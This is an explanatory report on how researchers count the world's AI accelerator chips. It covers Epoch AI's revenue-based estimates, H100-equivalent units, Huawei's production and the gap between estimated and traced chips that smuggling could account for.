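# Counting the World's AI Chips and Estimating How Many Are Missing

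## What a count of AI chips measures and how a gap arises

AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors that specialise in the very large numbers of simultaneous multiplications and additions needed to train and run AI models. Nvidia's GPUs, which descend from graphics chips, are the most common. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and Amazon designs a line called Trainium. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a price of $34,000 for Nvidia's H100 at its release in 2022, and a power draw of around 1,000 watts for a single chip at full load.

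Epoch AI, a research institute that gathers data on AI, estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million of these chips by the end of 2025. No government or company publishes a full count, so people infer the number from records made as chips move from the factory to the data centre. Many different firms and governments hold these records, and hardly any of the records were made to count chips.

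### From the designer to the data centre

A designer such as Nvidia spends a year or more on an AI chip's design files, then sends them to a fab, the factory that makes the silicon. The fab works on wafers, which *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes as thin circular slices of silicon, typically 300 mm across. The fab cuts each wafer into dies, and the share of dies that work is the yield. Wafer orders are therefore the earliest record of future AI chips. Multiplying the number of wafers by the dies per wafer and the yield gives the number of working dies, but fabs and their customers mostly keep those figures private. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all AI chips. Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restrict its access to TSMC.

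To become an AI chip, a working die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast stacked memory made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and a packaging step that joins the memory to the processor. Few firms make the memory or do the packaging in quantity, so memory sales and packaging capacity provide a second way to estimate output, though it can mislead. In early 2025 Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to estimate that 1.1 to 1.4 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips would be produced that year. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) argues that this is too low and estimates about 2 million. Two data centre campuses alone held about 1.3 million of the chips by January 2026.

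When the designer sells a chip, it records the sale as revenue. For Nvidia this is the best record available, because accounting rules let a company report revenue only after it has delivered the goods. In 2024 Epoch AI converted about $90 billion of Nvidia's chip revenue into roughly 3 million chips by dividing it by a price per chip, although the price of an H100 might have been anywhere from $20,000 to $40,000. Google buys its TPUs from the chip company Broadcom, so the revenue from those chips appears in Broadcom's accounts.

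After that, chips become harder to trace. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each issues an invoice, but outsiders rarely see it. Nvidia reports how much of its revenue comes from its largest customers but doesn't name them, and a large customer may be a reseller. Customs offices record servers that cross a border, and those records can at least show which country chips went to. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises one estimate by country, in which 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China.

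The chips end up in data centres, which are hard to build without permits, cooling equipment that satellites can photograph, and a large supply of electricity. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so 100,000 chips of 1,000 watts each imply a load of about 200 megawatts. This evidence can locate a data centre, but it doesn't establish who owns the chips inside, and still less who uses them. For example, OpenAI gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and a Chinese firm can rent chips in another country without importing any.

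The records also count chips at different stages. Epoch AI tries to count chips that are delivered and ready for installation, whether or not a data centre has switched them on. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to mainland China. Those chips belong in a count of sales but would not appear in a survey of data centres.

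### Adding up unlike chips

A simple count of AI chips gives a five-year-old processor the same weight as a new one. By late 2025, Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips sold but over 66% of the computing capacity. According to a data note in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the number of TPUs Broadcom shipped rose by about 65% in the third quarter of 2026, while their computing capacity doubled because the newer chips were faster.

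Researchers therefore convert everything into H100-equivalents (H100e), where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of the H100)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. Nvidia's older A100 performs fewer than an H100. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* converts the estimated 147,645 A100s sold in early 2022 into 46,554 H100e, a ratio of 0.315. A million TPUv7s and a million A100s would therefore count as 2 million chips or about 2.6 million H100e.

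The "8-bit" in the formula matters because a chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Fewer bits mean less precision but more speed, and as a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed. If every chip gained equally, the choice of format would not affect the ratio between two chips, and often it doesn't. The reference table in *Hardware Assumptions and Units* lists 16-bit speeds of 312 trillion operations per second for the A100 and 989 trillion for the H100, which again gives a ratio of 0.315. But 8-bit numbers can be integers (INT8) or floating-point numbers (FP8), and the A100 has no FP8 mode. A developer whose software depends on FP8 would have to use the A100's 16-bit speed, and would compare 312 trillion with the H100's 1,979 trillion. The ratio then drops to 0.16, and the same 147,645 chips count as about 23,300 H100e instead of about 46,600.

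Epoch AI now uses 8-bit speeds because the major laboratories train and run models in 8-bit formats. Its 2024 estimate used 16-bit speeds. IFP, an American think tank, notes that US export controls set thresholds in a different unit, total processing performance, which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits. The H100 therefore scores about 15,800 whether it is measured at 8 bits or 16.

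All of these units are based on chips' specification sheets. Performance in real work also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data, and an index that includes both can grow at a different rate. Jason Li of Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6 times. The specifications themselves are also sometimes uncertain. Published 16-bit speeds for Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, depending on the variant, so even with an exact count of those chips, their total in H100e would be uncertain by about 40%.

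### Deliveries minus losses

Every count rests on the fact that today's stock of chips equals all past deliveries minus the chips that have failed or that owners have retired. Estimators put nearly all their effort into deliveries. Epoch AI does not subtract retirements, but this causes little error because older chips are a small share of a fast-growing total. If deliveries start at 100,000 H100e and triple every year, the first year's chips make up only 2.5% of all deliveries by the end of the fourth year.

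| Year | Deliveries (H100e) | Share of the five-year total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1% |
| 2 | 300,000 | 2% |
| 3 | 900,000 | 7% |
| 4 | 2,700,000 | 22% |
| 5 | 8,100,000 | 67% |

The total is 12.1 million, and 89% of it comes from the last two years. If every chip from the first two years had failed, the stock would be only 3% smaller. If the estimate had missed a third of actual deliveries in the first three years, the stock would be about 5% larger than the table shows. A 10% error in year 5 alone would change the total by nearly 7%.

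Actual growth has been close to tripling. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world stock tripled in H100e terms, and *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, the last two years account for 84% of all capacity added over a long series of years.

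Old errors matter more when the count is in chips rather than H100e, because older hardware makes up a larger share of the total. Performance per chip has risen about 1.6 times a year, so when deliveries triple each year in H100e, they not quite double in chips, and the last two years supply only about 72% of the chips. Growth may also stop, and some proposed agreements would stop it on purpose. Without new deliveries, old errors would no longer shrink as a share of the total, and only retirements would change the stock. A government could also explain a missing chip by reporting it as scrap. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) addresses this by treating broken and retired chips as working ones until somebody certifies their destruction.

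### The residual

The residual is the number of chips that researchers think exist minus the number they can trace. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) calculates it from Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to named companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to "other owners", a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones.

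The size of the residual depends heavily on what counts as tracing. Epoch AI's survey of large data centres located facilities holding only 15% of the same 20.2 million chips. The other 85% counted as missing because the survey did not cover small sites, and nobody supposes they were all hidden. The survey has since grown, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the located share at about 44% of world computing capacity in September 2026.

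Part of any residual is error. The residual is a small difference between two large numbers, so a small percentage error in either becomes a large percentage error in the residual. For example, if an estimated 10 million chips exist and 9 million have been traced, the residual is 1 million. But if the 10 million estimate could be off by 10% either way, the true residual could be anywhere from zero to 2 million. Differences in timing add to the error when one source counts chips when they are sold and another when they are installed.

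Another part of the gap consists of chips whose ordinary owners nobody has recorded. A university or a small cloud firm that buys a few hundred chips from a reseller has no reason to announce or conceal the purchase. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that nobody can name the owners of between a few hundred thousand and several million chips, enough to leave "room for hidden facilities". The figures could be correct whether or not such facilities exist.

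The remainder is the hidden stock, the chips that somebody is deliberately concealing. Some certainly exist. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about 3% of the world stock. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that governments might stockpile chips ahead of a ban they expect, and might refuse to open military data centres to any tracking scheme.

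The residual would exist even if nobody had ever hidden a chip, because revenue models are imprecise and small buyers go unlisted. It is evidence of hiding only when it is larger than error and unlisted owners together would produce, so each has to be estimated separately. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's 5 million H100e at roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a stock of about 20 million. A 10% error in that stock would be 2 million H100e, three times the median estimate of everything smuggled into China.

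A small gap doesn't prove that no chips were smuggled, either. If a smuggler buys through a front company, the count may include the chips as traced but under the wrong owner. Chips from a manufacturer outside the count are in neither of the two numbers, so they don't affect the gap.

### Who needs the number, and how exactly

Researchers who study AI progress can tolerate a lot of error in chip counts. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's sales data extend about a factor of 1.5 above and below the median. If the stock of chips triples every year, an error of that size is equivalent to getting the date wrong by four or five months, which rarely changes a conclusion about trends.

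Export-control officials have a harder task because they care about particular places and buyers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes a US rule of November 2026 that restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. To enforce such a rule, the Commerce Department has to know where individual shipments went. It relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and checks on buyers abroad. It also needs a rough estimate of total smuggling to judge whether the controls work. Feldgoise compares smuggling to an iceberg and says it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% lies below the waterline. If 50% of smuggling goes undetected, the true total is twice the known cases, and if 90% does, it is ten times as large.

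Designers of international agreements need the most precision by far, because they worry about an absolute number of chips. Barnett points out that even if most chips remain easy to track, the rest could be enough for a large secret training run. By Barnett's figures, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, which is 0.05 or 0.5 per cent of a stock of 20 million. The share needed to reach a given level of ability also shrinks over time, because better algorithms require less computation and the total stock keeps growing. Published estimates put the reduction in computation at a factor of 3 to 60 a year.

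## Chip sales: Epoch AI's global count

Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million AI chips comes from its database of chip sales, which it launched in January 2026 and last updated in November. Epoch AI calculated most of the estimate by dividing chip designers' revenue by the price of their chips. Its *Methodology* describes the calculation for six designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon.

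### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia reports its data centre revenue every quarter and separates networking equipment from "Compute", which covers the chips and the servers around them. Compute revenue was about $11 billion in the year to January 2023 and $102 billion in the year to January 2025. A little of this comes from software and renting out computing capacity, so Epoch AI counts 95 to 99% of Compute revenue as hardware.

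Epoch AI then splits this revenue by chip model, because prices differ several-fold. Nvidia gives no regular breakdown, but its executives often mention chips' shares of revenue on earnings calls. Most of the revenue comes from two generations of chips, Hopper and its successor Blackwell. Hopper includes the H100 and the slightly improved H200, while Blackwell includes the B200 and the later B300. Nvidia also made weaker chips for China, such as the H20, to comply with US export controls. Epoch AI estimates revenue from these chips mainly using China's share of Nvidia's sales.

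Nvidia publishes no price list either, so Epoch AI sets a price range for each chip from press reports and analysts' estimates. Nvidia's customers mostly buy Blackwell chips in racks of 72, and estimates for a rack of B200s run from $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per chip. Epoch AI uses a lower range of $33,000 to $42,000 per chip because some of that money counts as networking revenue and some goes to other firms that assemble the servers.

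Take the quarter from February to April 2025. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s, about 13% of its compute revenue, which implies a total of about $35 billion. If 97% of that was hardware, $34 billion remains. Nvidia put Blackwell's share at nearly 70%, which leaves about 17% for Hopper. Dividing by the middle of each price range gives the number of chips:

| Chip | Share | Revenue | Price per chip | Chips | H100e |
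|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 (Blackwell) | 70% | $23.8 billion | $37,200 | 640,000 | 1,620,000 |
| H100 and H200 (Hopper) | 17% | $5.8 billion | $25,600 | 226,000 | 226,000 |
| H20 | 13% | $4.4 billion | $11,400 | 388,000 | 58,000 |

That makes about 1.25 million chips, or 1.9 million H100e. The H20s are 31% of the chips and only 3% of the capacity.

Nvidia's financial quarters end about a month later than calendar quarters. To estimate sales for January to March 2025, Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia sold chips at a constant rate within each financial quarter. It adds two thirds of the sales from the quarter above to one third of the sales from the quarter before, when Blackwell revenue was $11 billion. For the B200, this rough calculation gives about 524,000 chips, close to the 520,940 that Epoch AI publishes.

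The published figure is the median of a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times, drawing prices, revenue shares and the other inputs at random from their ranges each time. The 90% confidence interval runs from the 5th percentile of the results to the 95th. For the B200 in that quarter, it is 444,056 to 608,605, or from about 15% below the median to about 17% above it. Most of this spread comes from uncertainty about price. In the table above, moving the B200's price from one end of its range to the other changes the count from 567,000 to 721,000.

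An error in the revenue split can also make the chip count too high and the capacity estimate too low, or the reverse. A billion dollars buys about 27,000 B200s, equivalent to 68,000 H100e, or about 83,000 H20s, equivalent to 12,500 H100e. If Epoch AI assigned a billion dollars of B200 revenue to the H20, it would overcount chips by about 56,000 and undercount capacity by about 56,000 H100e.

### The check against Nvidia's own figures

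In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding sales to China. His slide listed 6 million Blackwell GPUs because it counted the two dies in each chip separately. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hopper GPUs, about 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs, about 15% too low. These errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips, 6.84 million against 7 million, but the model's total in H100e is about 7% too low because each Blackwell chip counts for about 2.5 H100s.

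The close match on Hopper isn't an independent test of the model, because Epoch AI partly fitted its Hopper figure to Nvidia's disclosure. Huang also said that the 4 million Hopper GPUs had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI assigns about $126 billion to Hopper, which at $25,000 each would be 5 million chips. The model gets close to Huang's count only with an average price of about $30,000. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records how the prices came to be that high. In January 2026 the team fixed a bug that had made the model use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. The corrected model gave more Hopper chips than Nvidia had disclosed, so the team raised its price assumptions, and the total ended up almost where it had started.

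Blackwell is a better test, and the model's estimate was too low even allowing for its intervals. The upper ends of Epoch AI's quarterly Blackwell intervals add up to 2.97 million, just below Huang's 3 million. Unless Huang rounded up, sales in at least one quarter exceeded that quarter's interval. Epoch AI's estimate is 460,000 chips below Huang's figure, a difference equivalent to about 1.2 million H100e, even though Nvidia is the designer whose sales it knows best. Epoch AI thinks it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or set Blackwell's prices slightly too high, but it has not resolved the difference.

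### Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei

Google has used nearly all its TPUs itself or rented them out, so there are no sales figures for Epoch AI to use. It works from Broadcom's accounts instead. These combine AI chips with networking products, but Broadcom's executives have said that custom AI chips make up 65 to 70% of the total. In Broadcom's 2024 financial year, those chips brought in $8 to $8.5 billion out of $12.2 billion. Meta, the other main customer, reported spending about $1 billion with Broadcom, which leaves $7 to $7.5 billion from Google.

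TPUs have no market price either, so Epoch AI builds one from the cost of the parts. It adds up the processor die, the memory, the packaging, and the circuit board and testing, and then allows for Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Epoch AI considers margins between 50 and 65% plausible. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,000 at a 50% margin and about $2,860 at 65%, so the choice of margin can change the count by more than 40%. Outside estimates vary too much to determine the price. For the TPUv7, analysts' figures range from $8,000 to $13,000, while Epoch AI's median is $12,000.

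The split between TPU versions relies heavily on conversations with experts. In late January 2026, a few weeks after the first release, Epoch AI revised the split to assume quicker switches to new versions, and lowered its estimate of Broadcom's margins. Epoch AI says these changes raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by 5% and its estimate of their computing capacity by 36%.

AMD sells its Instinct AI chips openly but reports their revenue together with that of ordinary server processors. The company has disclosed that Instinct brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. For most quarters since then, Epoch AI has estimated Instinct's share of the combined revenue. In the second quarter of 2025 it assumed a share of 25 to 40% of $3.24 billion, or $0.8 to $1.3 billion. The top of that range is about 60% above the bottom, before accounting for uncertainty about prices.

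Amazon doesn't publish revenue figures that could be used to count its Trainium chips, so Epoch AI based its first estimate on two campuses that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. It assumed that the campuses' estimated 1.3 million Trainium2 chips were about half of all those in existence, which gave a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. In February 2026 Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI adopted that figure in March. It now estimates that the two campuses had about 1 million chips at the end of 2025.

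That correction removed 1.1 million chips, or about 740,000 H100e, from the world total, which is more than Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling into China. It also supports Morgan Stanley's packaging-based estimate for 2025, which You et al. had dismissed as too low. Epoch AI's revised figure for the year, 1.1 million, is at the bottom of Morgan Stanley's range.

Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and combines other analysts' production estimates. Cambricon is much easier to count because it publishes its unit sales in its annual report. It sold 117,436 chips in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 small chips for other devices, which leaves about 110,000 AI chips. At 0.26 H100e each, they add only about 29,000 H100e.

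Epoch AI's intervals for the third quarter of 2025, which predate the Trainium2 correction, show how much the quality of the evidence varies.

| Chip | Median | 90% interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 541,000 | 461,000 to 638,000 | 1.4 |
| Google TPU v6e | 729,000 | 563,000 to 921,000 | 1.6 |
| Google TPU v7 | 51,000 | 24,000 to 78,000 | 3.3 |
| AMD MI350X | 36,000 | 27,000 to 47,000 | 1.7 |
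| AMD MI325X | 20,000 | 8,000 to 36,000 | 4.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 150,000 | 125,000 to 175,000 | 1.4 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 575,000 | none | – |

The intervals are widest for chips that were just being introduced or phased out, when the split between models is hardest to know. Those chips sold in small numbers, so they add little to the error in the total. Huawei's interval looks as narrow as Nvidia's, but Epoch AI warns readers not to take it too literally because it isn't based on a revenue model. The Trainium2 figure of 575,000 chips for the quarter had no interval and was far too high. Epoch AI's revised timeline implies about 325,000.

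### The world total and its growth

The January 2026 release, which Epoch AI announced in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, put cumulative sales at more than 15 million H100e. It did not cover most of the last quarter of 2025, because Nvidia's latest accounts at the time ended in October. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total at roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. The number of physical chips happens to be almost the same, because the many chips weaker than an H100 offset the newer, stronger ones.

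Cumulative sales were about 16 million H100e at the end of September 2025, and Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that world capacity had grown by a factor of 2.6 in a year. If that year ran roughly from one autumn to the next, multiplying the two figures gives a rough total of more than 40 million H100e for late 2026. TPU sales are consistent with growth on that scale. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, compared with about 0.8 million in its table for the same quarter of 2025.

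To measure the growth rate, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the H100e sold in each quarter. The slope implies that sales have grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling about every seven months. Growth rates are less sensitive than totals to some errors. If Epoch AI's prices were all 10% too high, the total would be too low but the growth rate would be unaffected.

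However, the interval of 2.7 to 4.1 covers only the scatter of individual quarters around the line, and it is calculated as if growth were steady over the whole period, when it was very uneven. Nvidia's sales rose nearly sixfold, from about 77,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to 450,000 a year later. Growth for all AI chips since 2024 has been about 2.5 times a year, which is below the bottom of the interval. The figure of 3.3 therefore averages a surge and a slower period, and is a poor guide to the next few years. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. They may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any revenue from Rubin, Blackwell's successor, in the quarter ending in July 2026.

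### Chips outside the count

Epoch AI believes that the chip designers it leaves out account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity, which could still be up to about 2 million H100e on a base of 20 million. It bases this estimate on fairly shallow research into individual companies, on the supply of memory and packaging, and on the assumption that people in the industry would have heard of another large seller.

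The available evidence about these designers mostly supports this. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Intel had hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 of its Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper. It appears to have stopped reporting Gaudi revenue, and in mid-2025 it wrote off $361 million of related inventory. The count also leaves out Microsoft's own chips and those of start-ups such as Cerebras, and there is little public information about how many of these exist.

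This gap may be growing. In September 2026 Broadcom's chief executive said shipments of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta were increasing, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom had started shipping OpenAI's first chip. These shipments also make TPUs harder to count, since more of Broadcom's revenue now comes from customers other than Google.

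Epoch AI also leaves out gaming GPUs, chips for cars and other hardware that companies don't sell for data centres. Some of this hardware can run small AI models, but it is less suitable for large ones. Close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue in recent years has come from data centre products. The count also omits chips sold before 2022, and those sold before 2024 by designers other than Nvidia and Google. Sales have grown so much since then that these older chips are a very small part of the total.

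Epoch AI leaves out sales of Nvidia's L40, a cheaper data centre chip, and counts the revenue as H100 sales, which inflates the total. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 to $3 billion in 2023. At Epoch AI's H100 price for that year, this would add between 65,000 and 98,000 H100s that don't exist.

The count normally includes smuggled Nvidia chips, because Nvidia recorded revenue when it sold them to their first buyer. It would miss chips altogether only if their designer published no financial accounts and no analyst tracked its production.

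The gap between chips delivered and chips running is much larger. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. But Nvidia may record revenue when it delivers to a server manufacturer, some time before the chips reach a data centre. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the delay between sale and operation was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. Between 4 and 8 million H100e would then have been in warehouses, in transit or awaiting installation for ordinary reasons.

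### Failures and retirements

In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that chip failures had removed about 7% of the computing capacity sold up to then, or as much as 27% under pessimistic assumptions. Epoch AI deducts no chips from its current database, though it says they likely last three to six years.

The sales figures confirm that retiring old chips would change little. If every chip stopped working after exactly three years, the stock at the end of 2025 would lose only the chips sold in 2022, which total about 280,000 H100e in Epoch AI's table, or 1.4% of 20 million. Even a two-year lifespan would remove only about 1.6 million H100e, or 8%.

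Failures among newer chips could matter more, because most of the stock is new. This estimate assumes that sales triple every year and that the same fraction of working chips fails each year, regardless of age. Under those assumptions, 7% of all chips ever sold would have failed if the annual failure rate were about 8%, and 27% if it were about a third. At the higher rate, fewer than 15 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would still have been working at that point.

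## Factory output: counting Huawei's AI chips

Huawei publishes little about its chip sales, so analysts can't divide its revenue by a price as they do for Nvidia. Instead they estimate how many chips the factories could have made. Huawei's AI chips are called Ascend, and their main manufacturer in China is SMIC, the country's leading chip foundry. Most estimates for 2025 focus on the Ascend 910C, which joins two large processor dies in one package, while the older 910B has one.

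### From wafers to chips

The calculation follows the production line:

chips per year = wafers per month × 12 × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per chip × packaging yield

Packaging yield is the share of packages that work after assembly. The formula assumes the factory has enough packaging lines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for every pair of dies. If either runs short, it limits how many chips the factory can make.

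Epoch AI's 2026 analysis of Huawei puts the area of each 910C die at about 665 mm², so about 77 fit on a 300 mm wafer. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a 2025 report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts SMIC's capacity for its most advanced wafers at 45,000 a month by the end of 2025. Nobody outside Huawei and SMIC knows how many of those wafers carry Ascend dies. Yield is also uncertain. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reported yields below 50%, and Dylan Patel considers a yield as low as 20% in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*.

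Suppose that a fifth of SMIC's capacity, 9,000 wafers a month, goes to the 910C, and that 30% of the dies work. A year's wafers then hold 8.3 million dies, of which 2.5 million work, enough for 1.25 million pairs. With the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes, that makes about 1 million chips. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Input changed | 910Cs per year |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 million |
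| 2,250 wafers a month (5% of capacity) | 250,000 |
| 20,000 wafers a month | 2.2 million |
| 20% die yield | 670,000 |
| 50% die yield | 1.7 million |
| 95% packaging yield | 1.2 million |
| Only 2 million HBM stacks available | 200,000 |

As long as memory is plentiful, Huawei's AI chip output depends mostly on the number of wafers. SMIC makes Huawei's phone processors on the same production lines, and Patel and colleagues argue that Huawei could make fewer phones and use those wafers for AI chips. Their range for the wafers used for AI chips runs from a single-digit percentage of capacity to 20,000 a month, which changes the estimated chip output about ninefold. They also write that 20,000 wafers a month could produce millions of Ascend dies per month, but that many wafers hold only 1.5 million dies of this size, including defective ones, so the claim makes sense only as a yearly figure.

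The last row shows the effect of a memory shortage. Each 910C needs eight 16-gigabyte HBM stacks, or ten per working chip after packaging losses. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. With no other source of HBM, doubling SMIC's wafer output or yield would not increase the number of finished 910Cs.

Yield also depends on die size, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone processors work, only 12% of 800 mm² dies made on the same production line would work. The same formula gives 18% for a 665 mm² die and 35% for a 400 mm² die. This probably explains why the Ascend 950, Huawei's main new chip for 2026, uses two dies of about 400 mm². At those yields, a wafer produces about three and a half times as many working dies for the 950 as for the 910C. Each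 950 has less computing power, about 0.5 H100e compared with 0.76 for the 910C, but Huawei gets more than twice as much computing power from a wafer of 950s as from a wafer of 910Cs.

### Dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung

Huawei also built its chips from two foreign stockpiles, so its output in 2024 and 2025 says little about what Chinese factories can make.

One stockpile consisted of processor dies that Huawei ordered from TSMC through another Chinese company, Sophgo, to get around US export controls. Blablová and Rahman put the number of dies at over 2 million, while Patel and colleagues put it at more than 2.9 million. SemiAnalysis calculates in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that 2.9 million dies would be enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, assuming none are lost in packaging.

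The amount Huawei paid supports the higher number. Epoch AI says that Huawei bought roughly $500 million of these wafers. Making 2.9 million working dies would take about 42,000 wafers, assuming 77 dies per wafer and the 90% yield that Blablová and Rahman cite for TSMC. At that total, each wafer would have cost about $12,000, a plausible price for this older process, since Epoch AI estimates $17,500 for a wafer from TSMC's next generation.

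The dies could have covered all of Huawei's Ascend production in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. At a packaging yield of 80%, those chips would have needed 2.5 to 2.8 million dies. Patel and colleagues say SMIC made some of them, but Huawei could have reached these totals without any dies from SMIC. McGuire raises the same possibility in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). The firm TechInsights took apart 910Cs and found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*.

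The other stockpile was HBM. On 2 December 2024, the United States announced restrictions on selling it to China and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in December alone, and that China obtained 13 million in total. They consider the total enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, again ignoring packaging losses. An 80% packaging yield would reduce that to 1.3 million.

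Epoch AI estimates how much of this memory was left at the start of 2026. It assumes Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025, which used about 7.6 million stacks, including losses. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. This result is very sensitive to the assumed share. At 70%, the remainder would be enough for 150,000 chips, and at 90%, for 410,000.

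Smuggled memory adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates the amount from the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, which allegedly smuggled HBM. It attributes any revenue above their usual level to smuggling and converts it to memory at $15 per gigabyte. By this estimate, smuggled HBM in 2025 let Huawei keep enough of its stockpile to make another 150,000 chips, which raises the possible number of 910Cs in 2026 to 430,000. Epoch AI calls the smuggling estimate highly speculative.

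### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year, as *Huawei to produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025* (2025) reports. Other estimates for the same year run from about 300,000 to about 800,000:

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
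|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | up to 200,000 | – |
| Huawei's plan, as reported by Bloomberg (910C only) | about 300,000 | about 600,000 |
| McGuire, main case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 with Chinese HBM only |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. A letter from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) describes the Commerce Department's figure as the number Huawei could "indigenously manufacture". That would leave out chips with TSMC dies, which may have been most of Huawei's chips. Some reports also count dies rather than chips, and each 910C contains two dies.

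McGuire's main case comes from published reports of Huawei's plans. McGuire says the high case of 800,000 is double the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier. McGuire also says that SemiAnalysis expected only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but seems to have confused that forecast with the one for 2026.

Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 is almost the same as SemiAnalysis's, but the two are not independent because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's data on memory. For 2026, the two organizations agree on little except the number of chips that Chinese HBM can support, which Epoch AI puts at about 240,000. Epoch AI then adds the 430,000 910Cs described above, 80,000 chips with newly smuggled HBM, and 750,000 chips that use no HBM.

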